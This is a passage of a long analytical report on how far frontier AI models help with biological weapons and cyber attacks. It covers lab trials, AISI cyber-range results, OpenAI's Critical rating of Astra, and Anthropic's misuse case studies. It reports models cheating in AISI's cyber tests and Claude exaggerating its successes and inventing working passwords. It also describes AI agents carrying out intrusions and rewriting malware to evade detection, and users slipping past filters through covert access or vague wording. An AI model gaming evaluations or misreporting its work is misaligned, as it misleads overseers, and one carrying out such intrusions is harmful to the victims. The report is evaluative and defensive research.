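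The two tests were also scored differently. Anthropic gave partial credit, so a plan can earn 63% and still be useless. In the laboratory trial, participants got no credit for the sequence unless they finished all three tasks. If Anthropic had likewise counted only plans without a critical failure, everyone who used Opus 4 would have scored zero.

Even the laboratory trial was easier than a real attempt. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and the participants didn't have to hide what they were doing. They practised the steps as separate tasks and never had to combine them into one project. The trial therefore certainly overstates how often a lone beginner would succeed with the whole project, though current AI could probably help more with laboratory tasks than the trial suggests.

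### What the developers concluded

The developers took precautions before they had clear evidence of the risk. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had added safeguards to Opus 4 in May for a similar reason, and Google also strengthened its precautions that year. Hindustan Times reports that all three companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background.

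"We can't rule it out" is a much weaker claim than "it helps", and the laboratory trial, which ended after these decisions, doesn't show that they were mistaken. A great many people could die if necessary safeguards were left out, whereas unnecessary ones mostly cost money and annoy legitimate biologists.

Anthropic's more recent findings vary by model. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Sonnet 5, one of its cheaper models, gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons, though it was uncertain about this. It found that the more capable Opus 5.5, released in September, had reached CB-1, the threshold for helping people who have basic training, but not CB-2, the threshold for replacing rare specialists.

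The case against CB-2 depends heavily on expert opinion. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to try to get dangerous help from the model and rate how much it added. *Section 2* gives their median rating as two out of four, which describes a model that saves meaningful time but doesn't consistently produce new insights. Mythos Preview tended to make its plans too complicated and had trouble telling workable approaches from unworkable ones. In another trial, using catastrophic scenarios, the judges found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

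Whether "saves meaningful time" counts as crossing CB-2 depends on how the threshold is worded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that, before Anthropic rewrote it, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker. Anthropic says in its August report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. A reader who sees only "CB-2 not crossed" could easily misread this as a finding that the models are of little use to such attackers.

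### Checks from outside

MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic that the model probably hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold, but was less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Anthropic's case rested mostly on expert assessments, which fewer than ten people may have done, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, replacing one or two could change the overall impression.

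MCNAIR also thought that one automated test, which involved designing genetic sequences, might have underestimated the model. People had two to three hours for the test, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use and could process about $50 worth of text at customer prices. Based on what scientists who do this work earn, MCNAIR estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget, so a fairer test would have shown how the score changed as the budget increased.

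MCNAIR could judge only what Anthropic had published. Anthropic let outsiders examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but has disclosed no similar outside check for chemical and biological dangers. SecureBio writes in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that some developers give evaluators more access than others, that companies often decide what evaluators may test, and that nothing obliges a company to act on the results. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses, and to protect developers from some legal liability if they submit to testing and fix the problems found.

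Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the few bodies that can test models without being paid by their makers. Its biology results, which EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) dates to December 2025, were in the news again in October 2026 after the head of MI5 warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. The institute had found that frontier models did better than its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. Models gave the beginners in Active Site's laboratory misleading help on a similar task. The institute cautioned that results from controlled tests might not carry over to real work.

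The British government has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. The companies could therefore pay up to two-thirds of the cost of a lab meant partly to keep their own products safe.

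## Cyber attack and cyber warfare: the stages and the tests

Researchers can test cyber abilities far more directly than biological ones. They can let a model attack an imitation company network and see how far it gets, without hurting anyone. During 2026, models went from occasionally completing an attack on a weakly defended imitation network to completing one every time on a much better protected network.

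It is less clear what this means outside the test. People use "cyber attack" for anything from a stolen password to a sabotaged power station, and a model that makes password theft easier may help very little with sabotage.

### Crime, espionage and warfare

Cyber criminals want money, and many use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Spies want information and usually want to keep collecting it unnoticed. Russian intelligence officers spent much of 2020 inside US government networks after hiding code in an update from SolarWinds, whose software many organisations use to manage their networks.

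In cyber warfare, a state uses a cyber attack to damage or disable something an enemy depends on. The best-known example of such sabotage is Stuxnet, a program that researchers discovered in 2010. It wrecked about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, and most experts believe the United States and Israel made it.

An attacker's identity and the effect of the attack don't always reveal the aim. In 2016 hackers working for the North Korean government stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. In 2021 a gang seeking a ransom attacked Colonial Pipeline's business computers. The company shut its fuel pipeline for several days, and drivers on the American east coast queued for petrol.

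Espionage and warfare are especially hard for the victim to tell apart. A spy in a power company's network needs much the same access as a saboteur, so a government that finds an intruder there may not know which it is. It might treat spying as preparation for war.

Most reported cyber attacks are not nationally significant. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that helps defend the country's networks, received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. It gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant, about 4% of all reports.

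### What would make a cyber attack catastrophic

The most expensive cyber attack so far was probably NotPetya, in 2017. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence, which had aimed it at Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world and, by an American government estimate, cost about $10 billion. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of people dead or gravely injured, so NotPetya would fall far short.

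To do that much harm, an attack would probably have to shut down an essential service in many places at once, for longer than people's reserves last. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand at the substations. An outage of several weeks would do much more harm, because water pumps, telephones, petrol stations and card payments all need electricity. Physical damage could make an outage last that long, because a large transformer can take a year or more to replace.

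Hospitals have less time to recover before patients are harmed. In 2024, London hospitals postponed thousands of appointments and operations after a ransomware attack on a company that runs their blood tests. One hospital trust later named the long wait for a test result as a factor in a patient's death. In finance, corrupted records would probably be worse than an interruption. A bank that goes offline for a day can reopen, but if attackers had altered its records and backups, it might not know how much money its customers had.

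Attackers can reach some of this infrastructure because it is old. ITPro reports that the energy sector has many systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet. Such systems can be difficult to update, and some can't run modern security software.

### The stages of an intrusion

An attacker has to learn about the target, get into its network, move from the first computer to the ones that matter, and then steal or damage something. AI can make each stage faster. It can also increase an operation's scale (how many targets an attacker can work on at once) and depth (how far into a network the attacker gets before running out of skill).

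Reconnaissance is mostly searching and reading to learn which systems the target has put on the internet, what software those systems run and who works for the target. This isn't very hard, but it takes time, so criminals have tended either to study a few rich victims or to send the same crude message to everybody. With a model, they could study thousands of organisations individually. Tom Lovell of Infinity Group, an IT company, told ITPro that the weaknesses attackers exploit are often familiar, and that AI changes how quickly and cheaply attackers can search for them.

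The NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, a deceptive message (phishing), the misuse of a valid account or a weakness in a remote-access service. AI can most obviously help attackers with phishing, because a model can write a convincing personal message to every employee in any language. AI can also search software for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

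Speed matters most after a flaw becomes public, when attackers try to use it before defenders install the fix. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws in internet-facing systems within hours rather than days, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

The first computer an intruder reaches seldom holds anything very valuable. To go further, the intruder has to map the network, take over more powerful accounts and break into one protected system after another, often without knowing what comes next. Because this used to take an experienced person, AI could deepen attacks most at this stage, and the main tests of autonomous attacks concentrate on it.

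At the last stage, data thieves often have too much material to read themselves. A model can search a huge stolen archive for the few documents worth selling or passing to an intelligence service. Sabotage is harder to speed up with a model because the attacker has to understand the particular plant, which may have unusual equipment and safety devices that no computer controls.

Like a biological attack, an intrusion is a chain of steps that all have to work. But a failed intrusion sets an attacker back much less than a failed experiment with a pathogen, and the attacker can usually tell at once whether something worked. Failure also matters less to an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is. Someone with a 30% chance of breaking into any one network has a 97% chance of breaking into at least one out of ten, if the attempts are independent. This helps a criminal gang a great deal, but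 it helps a military planner less, because the planner may need one particular network and a failed attempt could warn the people who run it.

### Finding the costly stage

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to judge which of these changes matter. The researchers take a collection of typical attacks, break each one into stages, and look for the bottleneck, a stage that takes the attacker a lot of time, effort or knowledge, or that is hard to repeat on a large scale. They asked experts to estimate how demanding the stages of past attacks were relative to one another. Finally, they consider whether the abilities that models show in safety tests would make the bottleneck less demanding.

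Suppose an attack takes a skilled team 100 hours: 10 for reconnaissance, 60 for entry, 20 for moving through the network and 10 for theft. (These numbers are made up.) An AI system that cut reconnaissance to one hour might look impressive in a test of reconnaissance, but it would save the team only 9 hours. A system that cut entry time by two-thirds would save 40 hours.

This is more useful than a list of everything a model can do, and it also helps defenders. A bottleneck is where attackers struggle most, so it is often a good place to stop them. If AI is about to make that stage easy, defenders need to strengthen their defenses there or prepare to stop attackers at another stage.

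A weakness of the method is that the bottleneck changes as AI improves. In the example, once AI has cut entry to 20 hours, moving through the network takes just as long, so further improvement at either stage matters equally. Experts' estimates of the effort past attacks took will also go out of date if models work differently from people.

### Puzzles and practice networks

The simplest practical tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a small system and use it to retrieve hidden text. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 of them at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

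These challenges test one skill at a time, as the virology exams do. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must combine many steps. In its range The Last Ones, which imitates a company network, the attacker must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

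In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

The improvement from 3 to 6 is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because with only ten attempts each, two equally capable models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The older version had not completed it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

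Small gains in reliability can also have large effects in such a long chain. If the 32 steps were independent, a model with a 96.3% chance of completing each one would finish the whole chain in about 30% of attempts. Raising the chance per step to 98.4% would double the success rate to about 60%. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can retry one that fails, but the compounding effect is one reason models can seem to go quite suddenly from failing at a range to solving it.

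AISI gave the models up to 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). The models were still improving as they approached that limit, so they would probably have done better with more tokens.

The range was easy in important ways. The models started with access to the network, and the tests left out the people and most of the tools that would normally defend it. Models were also not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

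### How long a task can be

AISI also tries to measure the speed of progress. It estimates how long each of its smaller tasks would take a human expert, then works out a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be before the model's success rate falls below 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled about every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to every 4.7 months since late 2024, which raises the implied growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether these results are the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

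By then, the test was almost too easy for the models. AISI had only six tasks that it thought would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI had set this limit to keep results comparable with those of older models. Without it, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

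The human times are uncertain too, because AISI timed people on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. But the trend doesn't depend on any one model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out.

Other researchers have found similar rates. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested hacking skills with the help of ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus estimated that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person about three hours. That horizon isn't comparable with AISI's, because a model can do longer tasks if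 it only has to succeed half the time.

In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may get credit for a skill it hasn't shown. On the other hand, much of hacking is looking for shortcuts that the designer overlooked.

### OpenAI's ratings, from High to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It did so as a precaution and did not claim to have proved that the model had reached the threshold.

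Six months later, OpenAI faced the same uncertainty about the next level, Critical. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of test results.

On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. A model meets the definition if it can either attack many well-defended critical systems through unknown flaws or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

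OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of the answers during training, so it made a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws while solving them.

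Experts then directed Astra at a web browser and an operating system that their makers had hardened against attack. Astra found new flaws in both. It built one attack that escaped the browser and ran commands on the computer, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

These results are serious because a flaw in a common operating system could affect hospitals, banks and government offices at once. But the published examples of attacks on hardened software cover one browser and one operating system, while the threshold requires "many" critical systems. The definition also requires a model to work without human intervention, and OpenAI's summary makes the slightly weaker claim that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", given the right tools and access. The experts led the assessment, and the post doesn't make clear how much they helped.

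In an outside test, Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, and that attackers could use it to pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This more cautious finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, although the two companies may have defined "hardened" differently and given the model different tools.

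Irregular's results for separate skills show that Astra is better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in, but hardly any better at avoiding detection. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. On evasion, it scored 52%, compared with 51%.

As with its biological ratings, OpenAI would have had good reason to choose the higher level even if it was unsure, so the rating is better evidence that OpenAI took the risk seriously than that Astra fully meets the definition. OpenAI still began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

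### Zero Energy

Later tests by AISI give some support to the Critical rating. After models began to finish The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its security design.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In November GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts it completed, and a technical fault unrelated to the model ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

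| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the goal | Planted by the designers | None planted |
| Security controls | Weak | Stronger, including encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on the computers |
| Human defenders | None | None |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Meant to be outside, but in effect inside |
| Result | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 in April, 6 of 10 in May | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 in November |

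The models' methods may matter more than the score. In The Last Ones, a model can succeed by finding a path that someone built into it. In Zero Energy, AISI gave the models a goal but no hints, and did not itself know of a complete path. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

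This comes close to the second of OpenAI's two Critical abilities, which is devising new kinds of attack from a broad goal. The Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, from CursDeGuvernare, treats the behaviour as support for OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models. That seems fair, but AISI's imitation company was not a critical system like a power grid, and its defences had gaps.

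The most important gap was a configuration error that let the models reach internal systems from the start, so they didn't have to break in from outside, though they still had no passwords. AISI had also turned off some of Windows' built-in protection because it didn't work well on simulated computers, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no real users. It also had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. Automated protection was running, but no security team investigated or responded to alerts.

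However, not all the differences made the test easier. AISI thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a person steering the model could all improve the results, and that the models' abilities probably exceed what it observed. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is true of the models' skill in a simulation like this one, but not necessarily of their chances against a real company, where security staff might cut them off after an hour.

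Twelve successes in twelve attempts are also less conclusive than they seem. A model with a true success rate of 80% would still succeed 12 times in a row about 7% of the time. All 12 attempts were on the same network, so they are good evidence that the model can reliably break this network but much weaker evidence about any other.

The low cost is harder to dismiss. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the typical price, an attacker could make a hundred attempts for roughly $17,000. This doesn't include the cost of getting into each network or obtaining such a model with its safeguards off. But few organisations could hire skilled people to spend 15 hours on each of a hundred networks for that money.

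### Doubts about warfare

The tests are consistent with Amodei's view that cyber attacks are much less likely than biological attacks to kill people. The results also fall short of showing a danger of warfare in several ways.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and said the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI similarly says in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) that a real attacker would also have to get past the model's safeguards, gain access to the network and avoid or outpace its defenders. Irregular's evasion score also supports this caution. An attacker who gets caught half the time can still make good money from ransomware, but a state that wants to hide in an enemy's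 power grid for years needs to avoid detection more reliably.

Many networks, however, have no capable security team. Haigh thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, given the security he commonly sees. The simulated network may have been safer than many real ones. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, he also warned that detecting such an attack helps only if defenders react in time. Weak security matters for crime because attackers can choose poorly defended victims. It matters for warfare only if power and water companies are also poorly defended, and the age of much of their equipment suggests that some are.

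A second doubt is whether a model can cause lasting damage to a real power station or waterworks, which no test has shown. The closest test is Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial controls. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result is little evidence about its ability to attack machinery. The newer version completed the simulation the next month. However, a seven-step simulation is still far from a national grid, where engineers can switch to manual control and each site has its own equipment.

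Powerful states can also do many of these things already. Hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 without modern AI, and Stuxnet is older still. Such attacks can be of limited use to a state that is willing to use bombs. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia kept attacking Ukrainian networks, but missiles and drones did most of the damage to the grid. When a government with skilled hackers chooses not to cause a blackout in another country, fear of retaliation is probably a large part of the reason, and a better AI model doesn't remove that fear.

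This is a good argument against the idea that AI gives Russia or China a wholly new weapon, but the number of attacks matters more than it implies. Failures at hundreds of sites that depend on the same few repair crews could be a catastrophe, even though a single blackout lasting an afternoon is only a nuisance. Preparing that many attacks, and keeping hidden access to each network as it changes, takes an enormous amount of skilled work, and skilled hackers are scarce even in large states. The tests suggest that AI could greatly reduce the human work needed, at least up to the point where someone has to damage particular machinery.

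AI would also help states with few skilled hackers, and armed groups that work for them. They have the most to gain, just as people with intermediate expertise may have the most to gain in biology. Haigh expects open-weight models to gain abilities like Astra's during 2027, and a government that used one would not have to get past a developer's safeguards.

The annual report of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicts that AI-powered attacks will repeatedly hit British infrastructure within two years, probably from Russia, China or other hostile states. But "attack" could mean spying, theft or a brief disruption as well as sabotage, so the prediction could come true without anything most people would call war.

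The tests so far are good evidence that AI makes crime against poorly defended organisations cheaper, and fairly good evidence that it could help spies who can tolerate being caught sometimes. They show less about warfare, because they leave out the defenders, the machinery and the political decision to attack. AISI plans to address a small part of this gap in the next version of Zero Energy, which will have better isolation between its parts. Models will start some attempts outside the network and others inside it, so that AISI can measure separately how well they break in.

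## Misuse that developers have detected

Most people use AI models that run on the developer's computers, so the developer can look at what a suspicious user asked for and what the model did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google regularly publish reports on what they find. These reports are the best public evidence of how attackers use AI outside of tests, but the companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can check very little of what they write.

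### How a company finds misuse

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, an investigation usually starts with a flag from automated tools, staff who enforce the company's rules, outside partners or public information. Investigators then review the activity to find out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. The company bans the accounts, uses what it has learned to improve its safeguards, and sometimes warns governments or other companies.

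OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators started with some AI-generated social media posts and found a fake think tank, supposedly based in Israel, that Russians were using to praise Russia and criticise the West.

A developer sees only what happens on its own service, though. It may see somebody write a malicious program but never learn whether that person used it. It can also misidentify the user, because criminals steal the digital keys that other companies use to pay for AI, which makes an attack look like the work of a legitimate customer. One political hacker whom Anthropic investigated worked for a month using only stolen keys.

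### The cyber cases of 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude did much of the technical work and also made decisions that criminals would normally make, such as which files to steal and how much money to demand.

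Three months later Anthropic described an espionage campaign by hackers it called GTG-1002 and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people it has caught misusing AI.) The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later Anthropic study, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) stress that Claude carried out the attack and decided what to try next, whereas earlier attackers had mostly asked it for advice or code.

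Outside experts doubted Anthropic's claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the attack. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else can. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack, which defenders could have used to check their own networks. Anthropic admitted that Claude often exaggerated its successes and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

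The percentage also depends on what is counted. A model can run thousands of commands while its operator makes five decisions, so counting actions would attribute nearly all the work to the model. But the hackers chose the targets and built the system that let Claude work alone, which may have taken most of the skill.

### Spies and extortionists in 2026

Anthropic published its next large collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, in September 2026. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and this time includes technical traces for several groups.

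One of them, GTG-20006, appears to be a Russian espionage group. Anthropic says its evidence fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian intelligence hackers behind the SolarWinds operation. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including some it had only scouted or planned to attack. It was especially interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts, stole the software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

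GTG-20006 used AI at every stage. Most worryingly, when security software recognised one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the software no longer recognised it. Defenders have long relied on each detection forcing attackers to spend days or weeks on new work. Anthropic concludes that attackers could now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond, but it gives no figures for the time saved.

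The other main case, GTG-50014, concerns criminals whom Anthropic suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They gave the AI a general goal and let it work out the rest, often without understanding the networks they were in.

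| Case | What people did | What AI did | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, August 2025 | Set the aim, demanded payment | Much of the intrusion, choice of files, ransom amounts | At least 17 organisations |
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | Chose targets, built the system, made the main decisions | 80–90% of the work, by Anthropic's estimate | About 30 targeted, few breached |
| GTG-20006, September 2026 | Directed intrusions, refined the AI's instructions | Built and repaired tools, ran phishing, sorted stolen data | More than 20 targeted |
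| GTG-50014, September 2026 | Set goals, demanded payment | Nearly all the work in one large theft | About 200 customers of one provider |

In all four cases, people still decided whom to attack and what to do with the results. None of these attacks caused a blackout or damaged machinery. The closest to this was a boast by ShinyHunters affiliates that they could control the electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, which Anthropic reports only as their claim.

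The attackers also used weaker models than the ones AISI and OpenAI found most dangerous in tests. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The cases therefore provide little evidence of what criminals could do with the best models of late 2026.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Spectacular cases may not be typical, so a larger sample is useful. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to methods in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE. This gave them 13,873 observations.

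Most of these people used AI to prepare. Of the accounts, 560 (67.3%) used it to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for the harder work of moving through a victim's network. But in the cyber cases Anthropic published in September 2026, AI directly carried out or coordinated a majority of the operations. Progress in AI may explain some of the difference, since the September cases are later, but Anthropic also says it picked them as the most notable and novel it had found.

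Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. They added up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They concede that better detection may explain part of the increase.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest. The number of methods a person used was about as poor a guide. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 methods, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous attackers stand out by orchestration, which means building a system in which AI links the stages of an attack and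 runs them with little human help.

This is plausible, and it would matter to defenders, who have often judged attackers by their skill and range. But the main evidence for it is one group, GTG-1002. The score also makes the conclusion partly true by definition, because an attacker who hands a whole attack to a model will get a high score for the model's contribution, even if the attack does no more damage than a skilled team's manual attack.

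The sample has limits too. Anthropic banned more accounts than these 832, and Guru and colleagues kept the ones with enough detail to classify. The sample probably underrepresents people who asked for one malicious script and left, as well as people careful enough to avoid a ban.

### Five biological investigations

Biological misuse is much harder to recognise than cyber misuse, because someone who studies how a virus spreads may be working on a vaccine, whereas breaking into an airline's database without permission is a crime. Anthropic published five biological cases in September 2026 and believes it was the first company to do so. It did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, and it does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

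In the first case, in May 2026, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research that would make a virus more harmful, and the virus was one that already infects people. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the experiments at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't sell it. Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities, but the platform's operator returned within days.

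Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its better models, so the scientist had to use its weakest ones. The company estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with clerical work and planning.

A third user had the much more capable Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. It proposed research on how certain viruses evade the immune system. The filters allowed the request because the researchers wanted to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

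The last two cases involved toxins, and both researchers worked on state-supported programmes with plausible medical aims. One told Claude to keep the identity of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. The filters mostly allowed this work too, because Anthropic had designed them to keep beginners away from known weapons.

Anthropic could not tell whether any of this was weapons research. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying of the first case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." The experiments would look much the same either way, and even the scientists may not know. Most of the thousands of people who worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

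The users' locations were easier to establish than the purpose of their research. In both toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the accounts because they came from places where it offers no service. This let the company act without deciding what the research was for, but the same rule would not apply to a scientist doing identical work in a permitted country.

Andrew Weber, the former Pentagon official who signed the letter to Congress, reviewed the findings before publication. He told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. His description goes further than Anthropic's. The company says the cases are evidence that scientists connected to worrying state institutions want its models and use concealment to get access to them, but not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

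David Stiefel is closer to right in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, where he warns against both dismissing the findings and overreacting to them. He may be too reassured that Anthropic disrupted the activity in every case, since the operator of the first platform quickly came back and its customers continued to reach Claude.

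Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. None of the five published cases involves a terrorist or an amateur, the people Amodei worries about most. All five users seem to be trained scientists, so the cases fit the threat from a state programme or an expert team much better.

### The ricin case in India

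In a criminal case in India, investigators allege a clear intent to kill, but it is uncertain whether AI played any part.

Police in Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men in November 2025 and accused them of planning a mass poisoning with ricin, a plant toxin, for the Islamic State. India's National Investigation Agency has since charged all three. According to Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*, the agency alleges that the doctor turned his home into a secret laboratory and that the men took guidance from handlers abroad. In its account of the charges, the agency mentions money, weapons and recruitment but does not mention a chatbot.

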